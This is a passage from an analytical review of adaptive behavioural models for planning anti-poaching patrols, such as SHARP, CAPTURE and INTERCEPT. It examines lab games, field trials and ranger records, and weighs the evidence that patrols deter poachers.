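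That example assumes perfectly rational poachers. The table shows the same example for SUQR poachers with a coverage weight of −4, at different levels of knowledge about the current patrol.

| α₀, the weight on the current patrol | Caught in the first fortnight | Caught in the second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 98% | 74% |
| 0.25 | 27% | 88% | 57% |
| 0.33 | 21% | 79% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 50% | 31% |
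| 1 | 2% | 2% | 2% |

The switch beats an even split only if less than a third of the poachers' belief comes from the current patrol. Yang, Ford and their co-authors were told in Uganda that villagers tell poachers where the rangers are going. Where that happens, the same plan could be disastrous. A smaller switch, such as 80% of the time in one area and then 80% in the other, would reduce both the gain and the risk.

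The model also makes poachers too easy to fool. If the ranger kept alternating, poachers who responded only to the last fortnight's patrols would run into her every time, for years. Real poachers would soon notice the pattern, and Fang and colleagues add that the ranger must expect them to adapt further. The model cannot represent a poacher who predicts the next switch, because its poachers respond only to a weighted average of past patrols.

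### Planning ahead or repeating a cycle

Optimising 100 rounds at once would take too much computation, so Fang and colleagues offer two shortcuts. PlanAhead-M chooses coverage for the current round and the next M − 1 rounds together, deploys only the current round's coverage, and plans again the next round.

A defender who replans every round can postpone a good move forever. Suppose a poacher always goes to whichever of two areas the guard left open last round. The defender gets 2 for catching him in the first area and 100 in the second. If the guard misses him, the defender gets 1 in the first area and 3 in the second. The guard was last in the first area, so the poacher is heading for the second. If the guard waits one round and then moves, the defender gets 3 + 100 = 103. If the guard moves now and returns next round, the defender gets 100 + 2 = 102. A defender who plans two rounds ahead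 (M = 2) therefore waits, then faces the same choice next round and waits again. This averages about 3 per round, while alternating between the areas would average 51.

Fang and colleagues fix this by discounting future payoffs. With a discount of 10% per round, waiting is worth 93 and moving now is worth 101.8, so the guard moves. (This discount is separate from SHARP's d.)

The other method, FixedSequence-M, finds a good cycle of M strategies and repeats it. This may be easier for rangers, who only have to switch between a few familiar patrol plans. Fang and colleagues proved that over T rounds, the best cycle of length M achieves at least

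(1 − Γ/M) × (Z − 1)/(Z + 1), with Z = (T − Γ + 1)/M rounded up

of the best possible average utility, after rescaling utilities to run from 0 to 1. The first factor allows for the first Γ rounds of each cycle, in which attackers still remember the end of the previous one. The second allows for incomplete cycles at the beginning and end.

For attackers who remember one past round, the guarantee over 100 rounds is 48% with a cycle of two strategies and 75% with a cycle of nine. Over five rounds, as in the poaching game, a cycle of two guarantees only 25%. These are worst cases, and actual results may be much better. However, Fang (2016) notes in *Towards Addressing Spatio-Temporal Aspects in Security Games* that the search for the best cycle is only approximate, so a computed cycle may not reach the guaranteed level.

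Fang and colleagues tested both methods on two sets of 32 random games lasting 100 rounds. The smaller games had 5 attackers, 3 targets and 1 guard, and the larger ones had 100 attackers, 10 targets and 4 guards. When attackers responded only to the previous round, both methods did significantly better than repeating one strategy or choosing the best strategy for the current round alone. FixedSequence needed much less computing time overall because it solves one problem for the entire game instead of one per round.

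The advantage was substantial when α₀ was below 0.5 and disappeared at α₀ = 1. It also shrank when attackers had longer memories. When they weighted the previous two rounds equally, a cycle of two strategies hardly helped, because the attackers always remembered the average of both, but a cycle of three or four still helped.

Fang and colleagues conclude that it is safer to overestimate attackers' memory than to underestimate it. When the defender planned for a memory of three rounds and attackers remembered only one or two, PlanAhead still did significantly better than the simpler methods. When attackers remembered four rounds, they could exploit the plan.

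In a further test, the defender also had to learn the attackers' SUQR weights. Fang and colleagues started with a probability distribution over possible weights and updated it by Bayes' rule, as the workshop version of the SHARP study did. They updated it after each round with PlanAhead, averaging the updates from that round's attacks, and after each stage of several rounds with FixedSequence. The results were close to those of a defender who knew the weights, and significantly better than with maximum likelihood.

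The simulated attackers followed the response formula exactly, and the defender knew the formula. The simulations show that planning ahead helps the defender if the model is right, but they are not evidence that poachers behave this way.

### Learning from patrols and learning from results

Attackers in this model learn only from patrols, so their beliefs are the same whether rangers took all their snares or none. SHARP's attackers know the current coverage and also react to past results. The heat map in the poaching game shows current coverage, which corresponds to α₀ = 1, so the defender in that game could not gain from attackers' outdated beliefs. Any benefit from planning ahead would have to come from influencing which attacks succeed.

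The two kinds of learning can produce different forecasts from the same month's attacks. Suppose a ranger splits her time evenly between two equal areas and poachers make ten attacks in each. By luck, she stops eight in the north and two in the south. In the model of Fang and colleagues, poachers still believe that coverage is equal, so they should split evenly next month. Suppose the model also has a simple memory term that makes the odds of an attack three times as high after a perfect record as after complete failure, roughly the ratio in the metro game. The north then has an attractiveness of −0.6 and the south 0.6, so about 66% of next month's attacks should fall in the south.

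A defender planning ahead knows which patrols attackers will have seen, because the defender chooses them, but does not know which attacks will succeed. If 40 attacks fall on 25 cells and each one succeeds or fails, one round has more than 10²⁵ possible records, too many to plan for individually.

A planner that combined both kinds of learning would therefore need to track attackers' beliefs about coverage and their record of results. For each candidate patrol, it could simulate a sample of possible attacks and outcomes, update the beliefs and the record, and estimate the average payoff over several rounds. The best plan would usually include conditions, such as moving rangers south if most attacks there succeed, rather than follow a fixed schedule.

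The defender would also have to measure how strongly attackers respond to each. The defender could isolate the response to results by comparing places with equal coverage but different results, as in the test suggested for the poaching game. To measure the delay in attackers' beliefs, the defender would have to change coverage and see whether attacks move at once or a round later.

Fang and colleagues left estimating α and Γ to future work, and Kar and colleagues set the strength of memory by formula rather than measuring it. A defender who cannot estimate these parameters could use regret-based methods, which assume less about how attackers learn.

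## How the adaptive model performed against rival models

Kar and colleagues compared five ways of planning patrols in their online poaching game. One used SHARP, and another repeated the same Maximin strategy in every round. The other three used fitted models that did not account for attackers' past successes and failures. These were P-SUQR and the Bayesian and Robust versions of SUQR, both with the curve for perceived coverage added. Every group faced Maximin patrols in round one, so the comparison began in round two.

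From then on SHARP beat all the other models, including Maximin, in every round on all four layouts. Kar and colleagues report that these differences were significant at the 0.05 level. The three models without memory all did significantly worse than Maximin in round two. The table shows how they compared with Maximin on the two symmetrical layouts.

| Model | Animals in the centre | Animals at the edges |
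|---|---|---|
| P-SUQR | Worse in round 2, better in rounds 3, 4 and 5. Ahead in total after round 5 | Worse in round 2, better in rounds 4 and 5. Still behind in total |
| Robust SUQR with the curve | Worse in round 2, better in rounds 4 and 5. Still behind in total | Worse in round 2. Still behind in total |
| Bayesian SUQR with the curve | Worst model overall | Worst model overall |

P-SUQR's least certain win came in round four, with the animals at the edges, where its lead was significant only at the 0.15 level. If the two plans were equally good, chance would produce a lead that large about one time in seven.

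Even on the layout where P-SUQR recovered, it needed all five rounds to make up for what it lost in the second. If a park has to restart the game after four or five rounds, P-SUQR would break even just before the early losses began again. Losses would also be harder to make up in a real park than in the game, which restores all 96 animals after each round.

### What the second-round scores mean

When the animals were at the edges, the defender's average score per attack in round two was −5.26 with P-SUQR, −0.18 with Maximin and −0.10 with SHARP.

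P-SUQR scored very badly. The defender loses the animals in a cell when an attack there succeeds, and catching an attacker can only raise the score. The attacked cells must therefore have held more than five animals on average, in a park that averages fewer than four per cell. Players had evidently found cells with many animals and few or no rangers.

Maximin's score of −0.18 includes a fixed reward for each catch, so the defender lost more than a fifth of an animal per attack. The corner cell on the other layout gives an idea of the reward's size. It has two animals and 25% coverage, so the defender loses 1.5 animals per attack there on average. If Maximin scored about the same on both layouts, a catch must have been worth about 5 animals to the defender, and catches almost offset the losses.

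SHARP's lead over Maximin was 0.08 per attack, or about three animals over 38 attacks. A ranger catching one poacher in a four-animal cell instead of missing him would make a larger difference, about nine animals.

Kar and colleagues presumably scored each attack by its expected value, given the coverage of the cell, because such a small lead could hardly be significant if the scores depended on where the rangers happened to be. With about 38 attacks, luck alone would typically move a group's average by around 0.7. Under expected-value scoring, Maximin gets −0.18 wherever people attack, as long as the cell has animals in it. SHARP can do better only if people mostly attack cells that it covers more than Maximin does, and it does worse if they find the cells that it covers less.

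So the small lead is evidence that SHARP's forecast was slightly better than no forecast. For a park, it may matter more that SHARP was the only fitted model that did not do worse than Maximin in round two.

### Why more elaborate models did worse

Bayesian SUQR, the model behind the original PAWS patrol software, came last. *Adaptive Resource Allocation for Wildlife Protection*, the paper that introduced PAWS, criticised earlier research for ignoring differences within large populations of attackers. Bayesian SUQR allows for those differences, but in the poaching game it did worse than P-SUQR, which treats all attackers alike. Kar and colleagues were surprised that models designed for a single round beat newer ones designed for repeated games.

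One likely reason is that fitting each attack separately can produce extremely large weights. With about 40 attacks in round one, a few such weights could distort the whole plan.

A better fitting method might have prevented some of the early losses. In the workshop version of the study, Kar and colleagues compared two methods on data from the groups that had faced the three models without memory, and found that Bayesian updating often predicted early attacks better than maximum likelihood. Even a Bayesian version that assumed a single kind of attacker was significantly better on two of the six data sets in round two and on four in round three. But nobody played against patrols planned with Bayesian updating, so it is unknown how many of the early losses it would have prevented.

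The comparison therefore tested each model together with one way of fitting it. This matters less when comparing SHARP with P-SUQR, because both use a single set of weights for all attackers.

Robust SUQR also lost to Maximin in round two. It is designed to be cautious, but only about which of its estimated attacker types will turn up. If all the types estimated from round one dislike long walks, its plan can leave distant cells open. Maximin protects those cells because it makes no assumption about how far attackers will walk.

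The curve for perceived coverage cannot explain SHARP's lead, since P-SUQR and both of the other fitted models had it too.

### One group for each model

The significance tests treat the players as the sample. They can show whether 40 other people would probably have made similar choices against the same patrols, but not whether the same model would have planned similar patrols if it had started from 40 other people's attacks.

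Each layout in effect gives a model only one independent trial, however many people take part, because early mistakes can carry over into later rounds. This is a serious gap. If, by chance, hardly anyone in a group attacks a distant cell in round one, the model will be fitted to show that people dislike distance, and its patrols will leave the far cells open in round two. Another group with three more people attacking the far cells might have faced quite different patrols.

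SHARP came first on all four layouts, which is better evidence than any single p-value. If SHARP and one particular rival were equally good, SHARP would beat that rival on all four about one time in 16. The early failure of P-SUQR also seems to be due to more than chance in one group, because the model still left cells with animals unguarded when Kar and colleagues fitted it to the attacks of SHARP's group.

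The researchers could check this more thoroughly without recruiting anyone else. All the groups on a layout saw the same Maximin patrols in round one, so their first-round attacks are interchangeable. They could pool these attacks, draw many samples of 40 and compute each model's second-round patrols from each sample. If P-SUQR nearly always left rich cells open and SHARP seldom did, group size would be much less of a worry.

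About one player in six dropped out between the second and fifth rounds. If people who kept getting caught were more likely to leave, the later rounds would have a larger share of good attackers, especially in groups whose defender caught many players. That would probably make SHARP look worse, and it could not explain the gap in round two.

### Wildlife security experts in Indonesia

The 2016 article also reports an experiment at Bukit Barisan Selatan National Park in Indonesia, in which wildlife security experts played the attackers instead of online workers. *Comparing human behavior models in repeated Stackelberg security games* describes the result as demonstrating SHARP's superiority.

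The experts were human subjects in a study, although the article calls it a real-world experiment. They were not poachers, and the result does not show that SHARP's patrols reduced poaching in the park.

Experts are still useful as players. They know much more than online workers about how rangers and poachers behave, so if SHARP also succeeds with them, its success is less likely to depend on players knowing nothing about parks. But an expert who plays a poacher may do what he believes poachers do. If he believes that they return to places where they succeeded, his choices will fit SHARP even if he is wrong.

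Maximin came very close to SHARP in round two even though it has no memory and doesn't use the map, which suggests that a model can do well without either. P-SUQR, which uses the map but has no memory, did badly in that round. The article's reinforcement-learning model has a memory and did poorly.

### Another adaptive model

Wang, Zhang and Zhong (2017), a group at Nanjing University, tested a different adaptive model in *On Repeated Stackelberg Security Game with the Cooperative Human Behavior Model*, which studies pairs of poachers who can work together. In their game, the protected area has two regions of nine cells each. Each player sees all 18 cells but can attack in only one region, and decides whether to cooperate. If both agree, they share their payoffs equally and receive a bonus.

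The model extends SUQR with a measure called inclination, which is derived from past attacks and represents how attackers adapt their choice of target. In round one, the defender used a Maximin strategy designed for perfectly rational attackers. Some groups faced that strategy in all five rounds, while others faced patrols based on the new model from round two on.

From round two on, the adaptive model gave significantly lower losses on both sets of payoffs. On the second set, all the average losses were between 3.5 and 4.1, so the improvement was at most about 15%.

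This result, from a separate team, again shows that an adaptive model can beat Maximin as early as round two. But Wang and colleagues did not test their model without inclination, so a version of SUQR that allowed for cooperation but ignored the past might have reduced losses just as much.

### Memory or caution

SHARP may have outperformed P-SUQR because it correctly predicted how people respond to success and failure. Alternatively, its patrols may simply have been less extreme, so that its mistakes did less damage.

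In the second round, most of SHARP's advantage over P-SUQR seems to have come from not leaving rich cells open, rather than from modeling attackers' memory. SHARP scored 5.16 points more per attack than P-SUQR. Maximin, which uses no attacker model, scored 5.08 more, or 98% of SHARP's improvement.

Kar and colleagues also tested SHARP with the discounting parameter d fixed at 1, on the layout with animals in the centre. This gave memory its full effect from round two, instead of the usual quarter in that round. This version performed significantly better than P-SUQR (at the 0.05 level) and significantly worse than full SHARP (at the 0.01 level). They attribute its advantage over P-SUQR to modelling how attackers adapt, and its disadvantage against full SHARP to relying too heavily on early data.

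The win is hard to interpret because the version with d = 1 also had less extreme patrols than P-SUQR in round two. The loss is better evidence that a strong memory effect was harmful early on. Full SHARP also has d = 1 in round five, so the two versions use the same formula there, and discounting can help directly only in rounds two to four. However, the test does not show that d needs to rise, because a constant value such as 0.3 might have worked just as well.

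The later rounds give more support for modelling attackers' memory of past attacks. By round four, P-SUQR was ahead of Maximin on both layouts, so caution alone no longer worked as well, but SHARP still beat P-SUQR. However, the SHARP groups had faced different patrols by then. Their attacks may have exposed more useful parts of the attack surface and given SHARP better weights. If so, the same data would have helped P-SUQR too.

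To separate the effects of memory and caution, researchers should compare SHARP with an equally cautious plan that has no memory. The defender could mix P-SUQR's coverage with Maximin's in proportions that make the result as far from Maximin as SHARP's coverage is. If an equal mixture had replaced P-SUQR in round two, with the animals at the edges, and people had attacked the same cells, it would have scored about −2.72, halfway between the two plans. Players would probably have moved once those cells had more rangers, so only an experiment can show the real score. If SHARP still did better than such mixtures, with both plans fitted to the same earlier attacks, caution could not fully explain its advantage.

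A second control would keep SHARP's formula but replace the recorded successes and failures with the average score that coverage alone predicts, 1 − 2x. A cell's score would then be the same whether attacks there succeeded or failed. If this version did as well as SHARP, then using the actual outcomes would not be improving SHARP's performance.

Kar and colleagues could run an easier test with existing data from the groups that faced Maximin in all five rounds. They could fit P-SUQR and SHARP to the early rounds and compare the models' predictions for the later ones. Patrol coverage never changed for these groups, so P-SUQR with fixed weights predicts the same spread of attacks every round, while SHARP predicts a shift towards the kinds of cell where earlier attacks succeeded. Both predictions would be for the same people facing the same patrols, so neither model could score better because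 it had planned safer patrols.

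## What poaching records and patrol trials show

The laboratory comparisons were possible because a computer recorded every attack and its result, but rangers can record only what they find. *Game Theory on the Ground* (Xu, Perrault and colleagues, 2020) reports that rangers in Queen Elizabeth National Park in Uganda made 89,491 observations on patrol between 2010 and 2016. Only 2,063 of these were of poaching, and the rangers saw the poachers themselves in only 111. Poachers were arrested or fined in 54 of those encounters and got away in the rest. The paper also quotes an estimate that rangers remove about 10% of snares.

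Undetected snares are an especially bad problem for SHARP, which needs the number of successes and failures for each target profile. When rangers remove a snare, they record a failure for the poacher. A snare they miss may well be a success, but it never enters the record. The record therefore consists of failures, apart from the occasional carcass that shows a success.

Suppose poachers set 20 snares in each of two cells, and every snare that rangers miss counts as a success. A cell's vulnerability is its successes minus its failures, divided by the total number of snares. The rangers find six snares in the first cell and one in the second, so the true vulnerabilities are (14 − 6)/20 = 0.4 and (19 − 1)/20 = 0.9, and the second cell is the better place to poach. The rangers' records include only the snares they found, which are all failures, so both vulnerabilities calculated from the records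 are −1.

Most patrol records show no poaching, but an area with no recorded attacks may still contain snares. For *Stay Ahead of Poachers*, Xu and colleagues divided six years of patrol records into one-kilometre cells and three-month periods. Rangers found poaching in 14.3% of the combinations of cell and period that they patrolled in Murchison Falls, 4.7% in Queen Elizabeth and 0.36% in Srepok, a wildlife sanctuary in Cambodia.

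### Modelling attacks that nobody found

CAPTURE, a model from Nguyen, Sinha and colleagues (2016), in *CAPTURE*, treats attacks as hidden events that rangers sometimes detect. It has two layers. The first gives the probability of an attack in a cell:

P(attack) = 1 / (1 + exp(−s))

Here s is a weighted sum of the cell's features, its current coverage and whether poachers attacked it in the previous period. Each cell has its own probability, so the model doesn't need to know how many poachers there are. The second layer gives the probability that rangers find an attack that did happen:

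P(find, if attacked) = coverage × P(noticing the signs, if present)

Suppose poachers attack a cell with probability 0.4, rangers patrol it with probability 0.5, and rangers who go there notice signs of an attack 40% of the time. If there is an attack, rangers find it with probability 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. If they report nothing, the chance that poachers attacked falls only from 40% to about 35% (0.4 × 0.8 / 0.92).

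To fit the model, Nguyen and colleagues start with guessed weights and calculate how likely a hidden attack was in each cell and period. They then use those probabilities to refit the weights, and repeat both steps until the weights settle.

CAPTURE was tested on 12 years of records from Queen Elizabeth National Park, using four years of data to forecast the next year. The table gives the AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen cell with poaching above one without. Random guessing gives 0.5. Commercial poaching targets animals such as elephants and buffalo.

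| Model | Commercial poaching | Other poaching |
|---|---|---|
| SUQR | 0.575 | 0.570 |
| CAPTURE without past attacks | 0.710 | 0.713 |
| CAPTURE | 0.748 | 0.740 |

Most of the improvement over SUQR came from accounting for hidden attacks and describing the park in more detail, including slope, habitat and distance to roads. Modeling dependence on past attacks contributed about a fifth of the improvement.

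The fitted weight on past attacks can still be very large. In one example it was 4.27, so an attack in the previous period multiplied the odds of another by about 70. Such a large weight suggests that poachers return to the same places, but it doesn't show that they learn from results, because CAPTURE treats successful and failed past attacks alike. The weight may also reflect permanent advantages that the model's seven features miss, such as a good hiding place beside a game trail, just as a house may be burgled twice because it is always easy to break into.

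The weights on coverage are less convincing still. For one type of poaching in one season, they were:

| Year | 2009 | 2010 | 2011 | 2012 | 2013 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on coverage | −10.69 | −4.35 | −0.70 | −2.21 | −1.78 | −17.39 |

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that patrols affected poachers more in 2014 than in 2013, and they describe the negative weights as the first real-world evidence that patrols influence poachers. But if each weight comes from a four-year window, as in their forecasts, the windows for 2013 and 2014 share three years of data. Poachers' behaviour can hardly have differed so much between two such similar periods, so the estimates are probably unstable.

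Coverage also appears in both layers of CAPTURE, which makes its effect on poachers hard to isolate. Suppose rangers double their coverage of a cell and find no more than before. The model treats detection as proportional to coverage, so its estimate of attacks falls by half. But the rangers may have walked the same trail twice, in which case detection may not have doubled and the estimate may be too low.

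### Decision trees without a memory

A year later, some of the same researchers abandoned this kind of model. Debarun Kar, who had led the work on SHARP, and Benjamin Ford were joint first authors of *Cloudy with a Chance of Poaching*, which introduced a replacement, INTERCEPT. The paper reports that CAPTURE sometimes predicted near-certain attacks on 80% of the park. CAPTURE also took about six hours to fit, which was impractical for rangers with limited computing power.

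INTERCEPT consists of five decision trees that vote on whether poachers are likely to attack a cell. A decision tree is a series of simple questions, such as whether the cell is near a road and whether it has many animals. Two of the trees also include questions about whether neighbouring cells look likely to be attacked. None includes questions about when past attacks happened or whether they succeeded.

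In the next table, precision is the share of cells the model marks as attacked where rangers found poaching, and recall is the share of cells with known poaching that the model marks. The score is recall squared, divided by the share of all cells that the model marks, so a model that marks every cell scores 1.

| Test year | Model | Precision | Recall | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | CAPTURE | 25% | 39% | 3.52 |
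| 2014 | INTERCEPT | 37% | 45% | 5.83 |
| 2015 | CAPTURE | 13% | 63% | 1.08 |
| 2015 | INTERCEPT | 63% | 41% | 3.46 |

Kar and colleagues say these results raise a fundamental question about whether complex behavioural models, including those based on quantal response, have a future in real parks. Their practical argument is strong, because rangers' records are sparse and noisy, and a park manager can read five short lists of rules and object to any that look wrong.

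The results are weaker evidence on whether poachers learn. INTERCEPT differs from CAPTURE in nearly every respect, so we can't attribute its lead to leaving out memory. The trees also use history, but more crudely, by learning to recognise cells where rangers found poaching at any time in the training years. INTERCEPT was also the best of 193 model variants, and the team seems to have compared voting rules on the same years it used for the final test, which would inflate the winner's score.

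One variant of CAPTURE used the previous period's coverage instead of the current period's, on the theory that poachers hear about patrols late. This should have helped if poachers respond to old patrols, as in the model of Fang and colleagues, but the score fell from 3.52 to 1.29 in 2014 and from 1.08 to 0.87 in 2015. CAPTURE was doing so badly by then that this is weak evidence about what poachers know.

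*Taking It for a Test Drive* (Gholami and Ford, 2017) also got good results from a very simple baseline, which predicts poaching wherever rangers found it in the training years. The baseline scored lower than INTERCEPT in 2014 and 2015 but higher in 2016, at 3.40 against 2.23. Poaching evidently stays in mostly the same places for years, so a forecast can be useful without modeling how poachers respond to success and failure.

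### Combining models and discarding weak evidence

Gholami and Ford reintroduced some dependence on the past with a hybrid model. It starts with a large collection of decision trees, but in the parts of the park where rangers find the most poaching per kilometre walked, it replaces the trees with a model that links each cell to its neighbours, to its own previous year and to past patrols. This raised the score by 4%, 13% and 3% over the trees alone in the three test years. The linked model did badly when the researchers fitted one set of weights to the whole park, which suggests that poachers behave differently in different areas, whereas SHARP uses one set of weights for all attackers.

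The next model, iWare-E, treats reports of "no poaching" differently depending on how far rangers walked. Gholami (2019), in *Predicting and Planning against Real-world Adversaries*, describes it as an ensemble of 16 groups of models. The first group uses all the data. Each later group ignores reports of "no poaching" from cells where rangers walked less than a distance that varies by group, up to 7.5 kilometres in three months. Every group keeps all reports of poaching, because a snare found on a short patrol is still evidence of poaching.

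In Queen Elizabeth, iWare-E raised the AUC of ordinary decision trees from 0.70 to 0.76 in 2014, from 0.63 to 0.71 in 2015 and from 0.61 to 0.71 in 2016. These gains are about twice those CAPTURE got from using past attacks, although the time periods and test years differ. iWare-E was also slightly more accurate than the hybrid model in all three years, and it ran in about three minutes, while the hybrid model took nearly three hours. With records like these, working out which cells with no recorded poaching really had none seems to improve predictions more than modeling how poachers learn.

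### Patrol trials in three parks

In the first field trial of INTERCEPT, rangers spent a month patrolling two areas of Queen Elizabeth National Park, each about nine square kilometres. The model predicted several attacks in these areas, and rangers had seldom gone there before. They found an elephant with its tusks removed, a roll of elephant snares and a cache of ten unset antelope snares.

They made 25 findings, against a monthly average of 2.28 in and around the same areas since 2003. Nineteen of the 25 were signs of trespassing, such as litter and ashes. Excluding those signs, they made 6 findings, against a monthly average of about 2.1. The historical average also isn't adjusted for how far rangers walked, and in areas they seldom visited, almost any extra patrolling would turn up more. Xu and colleagues call the results inconclusive because there was no control group.

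Conservation scientists led by Rob Critchlow ran a controlled trial in the same park, using patrols from nine posts. According to Gholami and Ford, rangers detected significantly more illegal activity in two of the three areas the scientists selected.

Later trials compared areas with high and low predicted risk, and the rangers weren't told which were which. The table leaves out the medium-risk groups.

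| Trial | High risk: finds | High risk: km walked | Low risk: finds | Low risk: km walked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen Elizabeth, Nov 2016 to Mar 2017 | 15 sightings in 5 areas | 129.5 | 4 sightings in 22 areas | 322.3 |
| Murchison Falls, Nov to Dec 2017 | 6 of 18 cells | 71.6 | 2 of 10 cells | 12.6 |
| Murchison Falls, Jan to Mar 2018 | 17 of 36 cells | 197.4 | 1 of 13 cells | 45.1 |
| Srepok, Dec 2018 to Jan 2019 | 14 of 42 cells | 103.8 | 0 of 36 cells | 84.1 |

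In the Queen Elizabeth trial, each area was a block of nine cells, and it counted as high-risk if the hybrid model predicted attacks in at least five of them. Rangers made about nine times as many snare sightings per kilometre in the high-risk areas. (Gholami and Ford give a twelvefold difference, which comes from dividing rounded numbers.)

That is a big difference, but it depends heavily on one area. Rangers saw snares in only two of the five high-risk areas, and the reported standard deviation fits only a split of 12 sightings in one and 3 in the other. Snares come in clusters, because one poacher may set a dozen along the same path, so it is safer to count areas than sightings. Rangers also saw snares in three of the 22 low-risk areas. If the forecast were worthless, at least two of the five areas with snares would still fall in the high-risk group by chance about 22% of the time.

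Gholami later extended the data to June 2017 and sorted the same 27 areas using iWare-E. Patrols made 20 finds in the areas it rated high-risk and 2 in the rest. These were the same patrols as before, so this tests a second forecast on the same trial.

The first Murchison Falls trial is hard to interpret because rangers walked about 4 kilometres in each high-risk cell and only 1.3 in each low-risk one. Per kilometre walked, they found poaching about half as often in the high-risk cells. But that rate is biased against the high-risk cells, because a cell with any finds counts only once, however much further rangers walk in it. Gholami argues that effort can't explain the whole difference between the risk groups across both Murchison trials, because the correlation between effort and finds was only 0.28. Comparing cells with similar effort would be more convincing.

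The second Murchison trial comes closer to that. Rangers walked 3.5 kilometres per low-risk cell and 2.5 per medium-risk cell, yet they found poaching in 8% of the low-risk cells and 21% of the medium-risk ones.

The best evidence comes from the Srepok trial. Rangers put almost the same effort per cell into high-risk and low-risk areas, and found poaching in a third of the high-risk cells and none of the low-risk ones. In the first month they removed more than a thousand snares, compared with the usual two or three hundred. The snare total is less informative than the comparison between high-risk and low-risk cells, because the sanctuary had more than doubled its number of rangers since 2016.

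All these trials test how well a model predicts where snares are, but not whether poachers learn. A fixed map of good poaching spots could do well in every trial if poachers kept using the same spots. To test SHARP's central assumption, researchers would have to compare poachers' later choices about places where attacks had succeeded and places where they had failed.

### The search for deterrence

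Patrol records might still show how poachers respond to rangers. If rangers remove only a tenth of snares and rarely catch anyone, patrols can work well only if they discourage future attacks. In a 2015 survey, villagers in Uganda said that more law enforcement would be the most effective way to deter them from poaching. But people may not act as they say they would in a survey, and conservation scientists have struggled to find a deterrent effect in patrol data.

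*Game Theory on the Ground*, by Xu and colleagues, reviews studies of whether patrols deter poaching. Anthony Dancer's 2019 thesis compared changes in patrol effort with changes in finds per kilometre across four protected areas. He found deterrence of snaring in only one, where the correlation was weak and appeared at a one-month time scale. Andrew Dobson and his co-authors studied how to detect deterrence from patrol data, but they used only synthetic data, so their work can't show whether real patrols deter anyone. Chris Barichievy's group found no clear evidence that armed rangers deter rhino poachers. Hannah O'Kelly's group also found no clear evidence of deterrence.

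The number of finds per kilometre patrolled is a poor measure of poaching. If rangers walk twice as far but mostly retrace their steps, they will find fewer snares per kilometre even though the poachers' behaviour hasn't changed.

More positive results had a similar weakness. Benjamin Ford found that rangers detected less poaching in places where they had switched from high to low patrol effort. This could mean that the earlier patrols deterred poachers, or that rangers found less poaching because they searched less. A study of Nyungwe National Park in Rwanda found that poaching was more likely to stop in cells that rangers had visited more often, but it didn't account for current patrol effort either. Andrew Plumptre and his co-authors found less poaching within eight kilometres of patrol posts, but they didn't test whether poaching fell after patrols increased.

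Xu and colleagues dealt with this problem by including current effort in their model:

P(find in cell i) = 1 / (1 + exp(−s)), with s = aᵢ + β × current effort + γ × past effort

The number aᵢ is the attractiveness of cell i, which is estimated separately for each cell instead of derived from terrain and animals. The weight β measures how much more rangers find when they walk further. If past patrols deter poachers, γ should be negative.

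A second version replaced past effort with past detections, mostly of snares. Poachers rarely meet rangers, so they may learn about patrols mainly by returning to find their snares gone. Detections are therefore the closest measure in the field data to SHARP's idea of failure. The table gives the fitted weights for both versions, each as the effect of a change of one standard deviation.

| Park | Past period | Current period | Past effort | Past detections |
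|---|---|---|---|---|
| Murchison Falls | 3 months | 3 months | −0.162 | −0.134 |
| Murchison Falls | Year | 3 months | −0.216 | −0.306 |
| Murchison Falls | Year | Year | −0.306 | −0.517 |
| Queen Elizabeth | Month | Month | −0.165 | −0.135 |
| Queen Elizabeth | 3 months | 3 months | −0.077 | −0.097 |
| Queen Elizabeth | Year | Month | −0.217 | −0.307 |
| Queen Elizabeth | Year | 3 months | −0.042 | −0.186 |
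| Queen Elizabeth | Year | Year | −0.306 | −0.516 |

Every weight is negative. An extra standard deviation of patrol effort lowers the odds of finding poaching the following year by 26%, and an extra standard deviation of detections lowers them by 40%. The effect of effort can be small over shorter periods. In Queen Elizabeth, an extra 1.4 kilometres of patrolling in a cell lowered the odds three months later by only 7%.

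### How far to trust the weights

Xu and colleagues conclude that detections deter poachers more than patrol effort does. Their results support this in six of the eight settings, but not in the two with the shortest periods in each park. They fitted the two effects in separate models, but rangers who walk further usually find more, so each weight partly measures the other effect. A single model with both would be a better test. The paper gives no standard errors, so it is unclear which differences are larger than chance would produce.

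The table's three Murchison Falls rows are nearly identical to three of its Queen Elizabeth rows. The other fitted numbers for those rows match just as closely, even though two of the three pairs compare periods of different lengths. Two parks 500 kilometres apart, one with three times the other's rate of detections, are unlikely to produce the same weights to two decimal places. Perhaps the same data went into both analyses by mistake. If so, the table contains only five separate results, possibly all from one park.

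Even a reliable negative weight wouldn't necessarily mean deterrence. A snare stays in place until someone removes it, so if rangers clear a cell in spring, they will find fewer old snares there in summer, even if poachers keep setting new ones at the same rate. This should matter less over a whole year, unless snares last that long.

Giving each cell its own attractiveness also biases the weight on past detections. Suppose rangers find poaching in a cell in exactly one of three years, and which year is pure chance. Across the three possible records, a year with a find is never followed by another find, while a year without one is followed by a find in two cases out of four. Nobody has been deterred, but in a model that compares each cell with its own average, finds would appear to prevent later finds.

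This bias is worst when there are few periods. The data cover seven years, so the year-to-year comparison has the fewest periods, and it also has the largest weights. The weight on past effort should be less biased, but it could still be biased if rangers send more patrols to places where they have just found snares. Xu and colleagues could measure the bias by simulating poachers who never react, fitting the same model to them and checking how negative the weights are. Until someone does this, the 26% is better evidence of deterrence than the 40%, though both are weak evidence.

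CAPTURE's large positive weight on past attacks and these results could both be right, although they seem to conflict. CAPTURE mainly compares different cells, and poachers keep using good ones. *Game Theory on the Ground* compares each cell with itself over time, and a month or year with more detections in a cell may be followed by less poaching there. Both findings would fit poachers who return to good places but avoid those where they recently lost snares, much as SHARP predicts. However, the likely errors also run in opposite directions, because a cell's lasting advantages can look like returning poachers in CAPTURE, while chance can look like deterrence in the later model.

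### Displaced poachers or clustered snares

If patrols only push poachers into the next cell, they may save few animals overall. To look for displacement, Xu and colleagues added the number of past detections in surrounding cells to their model for Queen Elizabeth. The weight was positive for every block size (0.399 for three-by-three, 0.383 for five-by-five and 0.562 for seven-by-seven), so detections nearby are followed by a greater chance of detecting poaching in the cell itself. With the largest block, an increase of one standard deviation in past detections nearby raises the odds of detection by 75%.

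The paper describes the effect as strongest for the narrowest block, but its own figures show it is strongest for the widest. It also presents the result as evidence that increased patrols move poachers to neighbouring areas, although the added term counts detections, not patrol effort.

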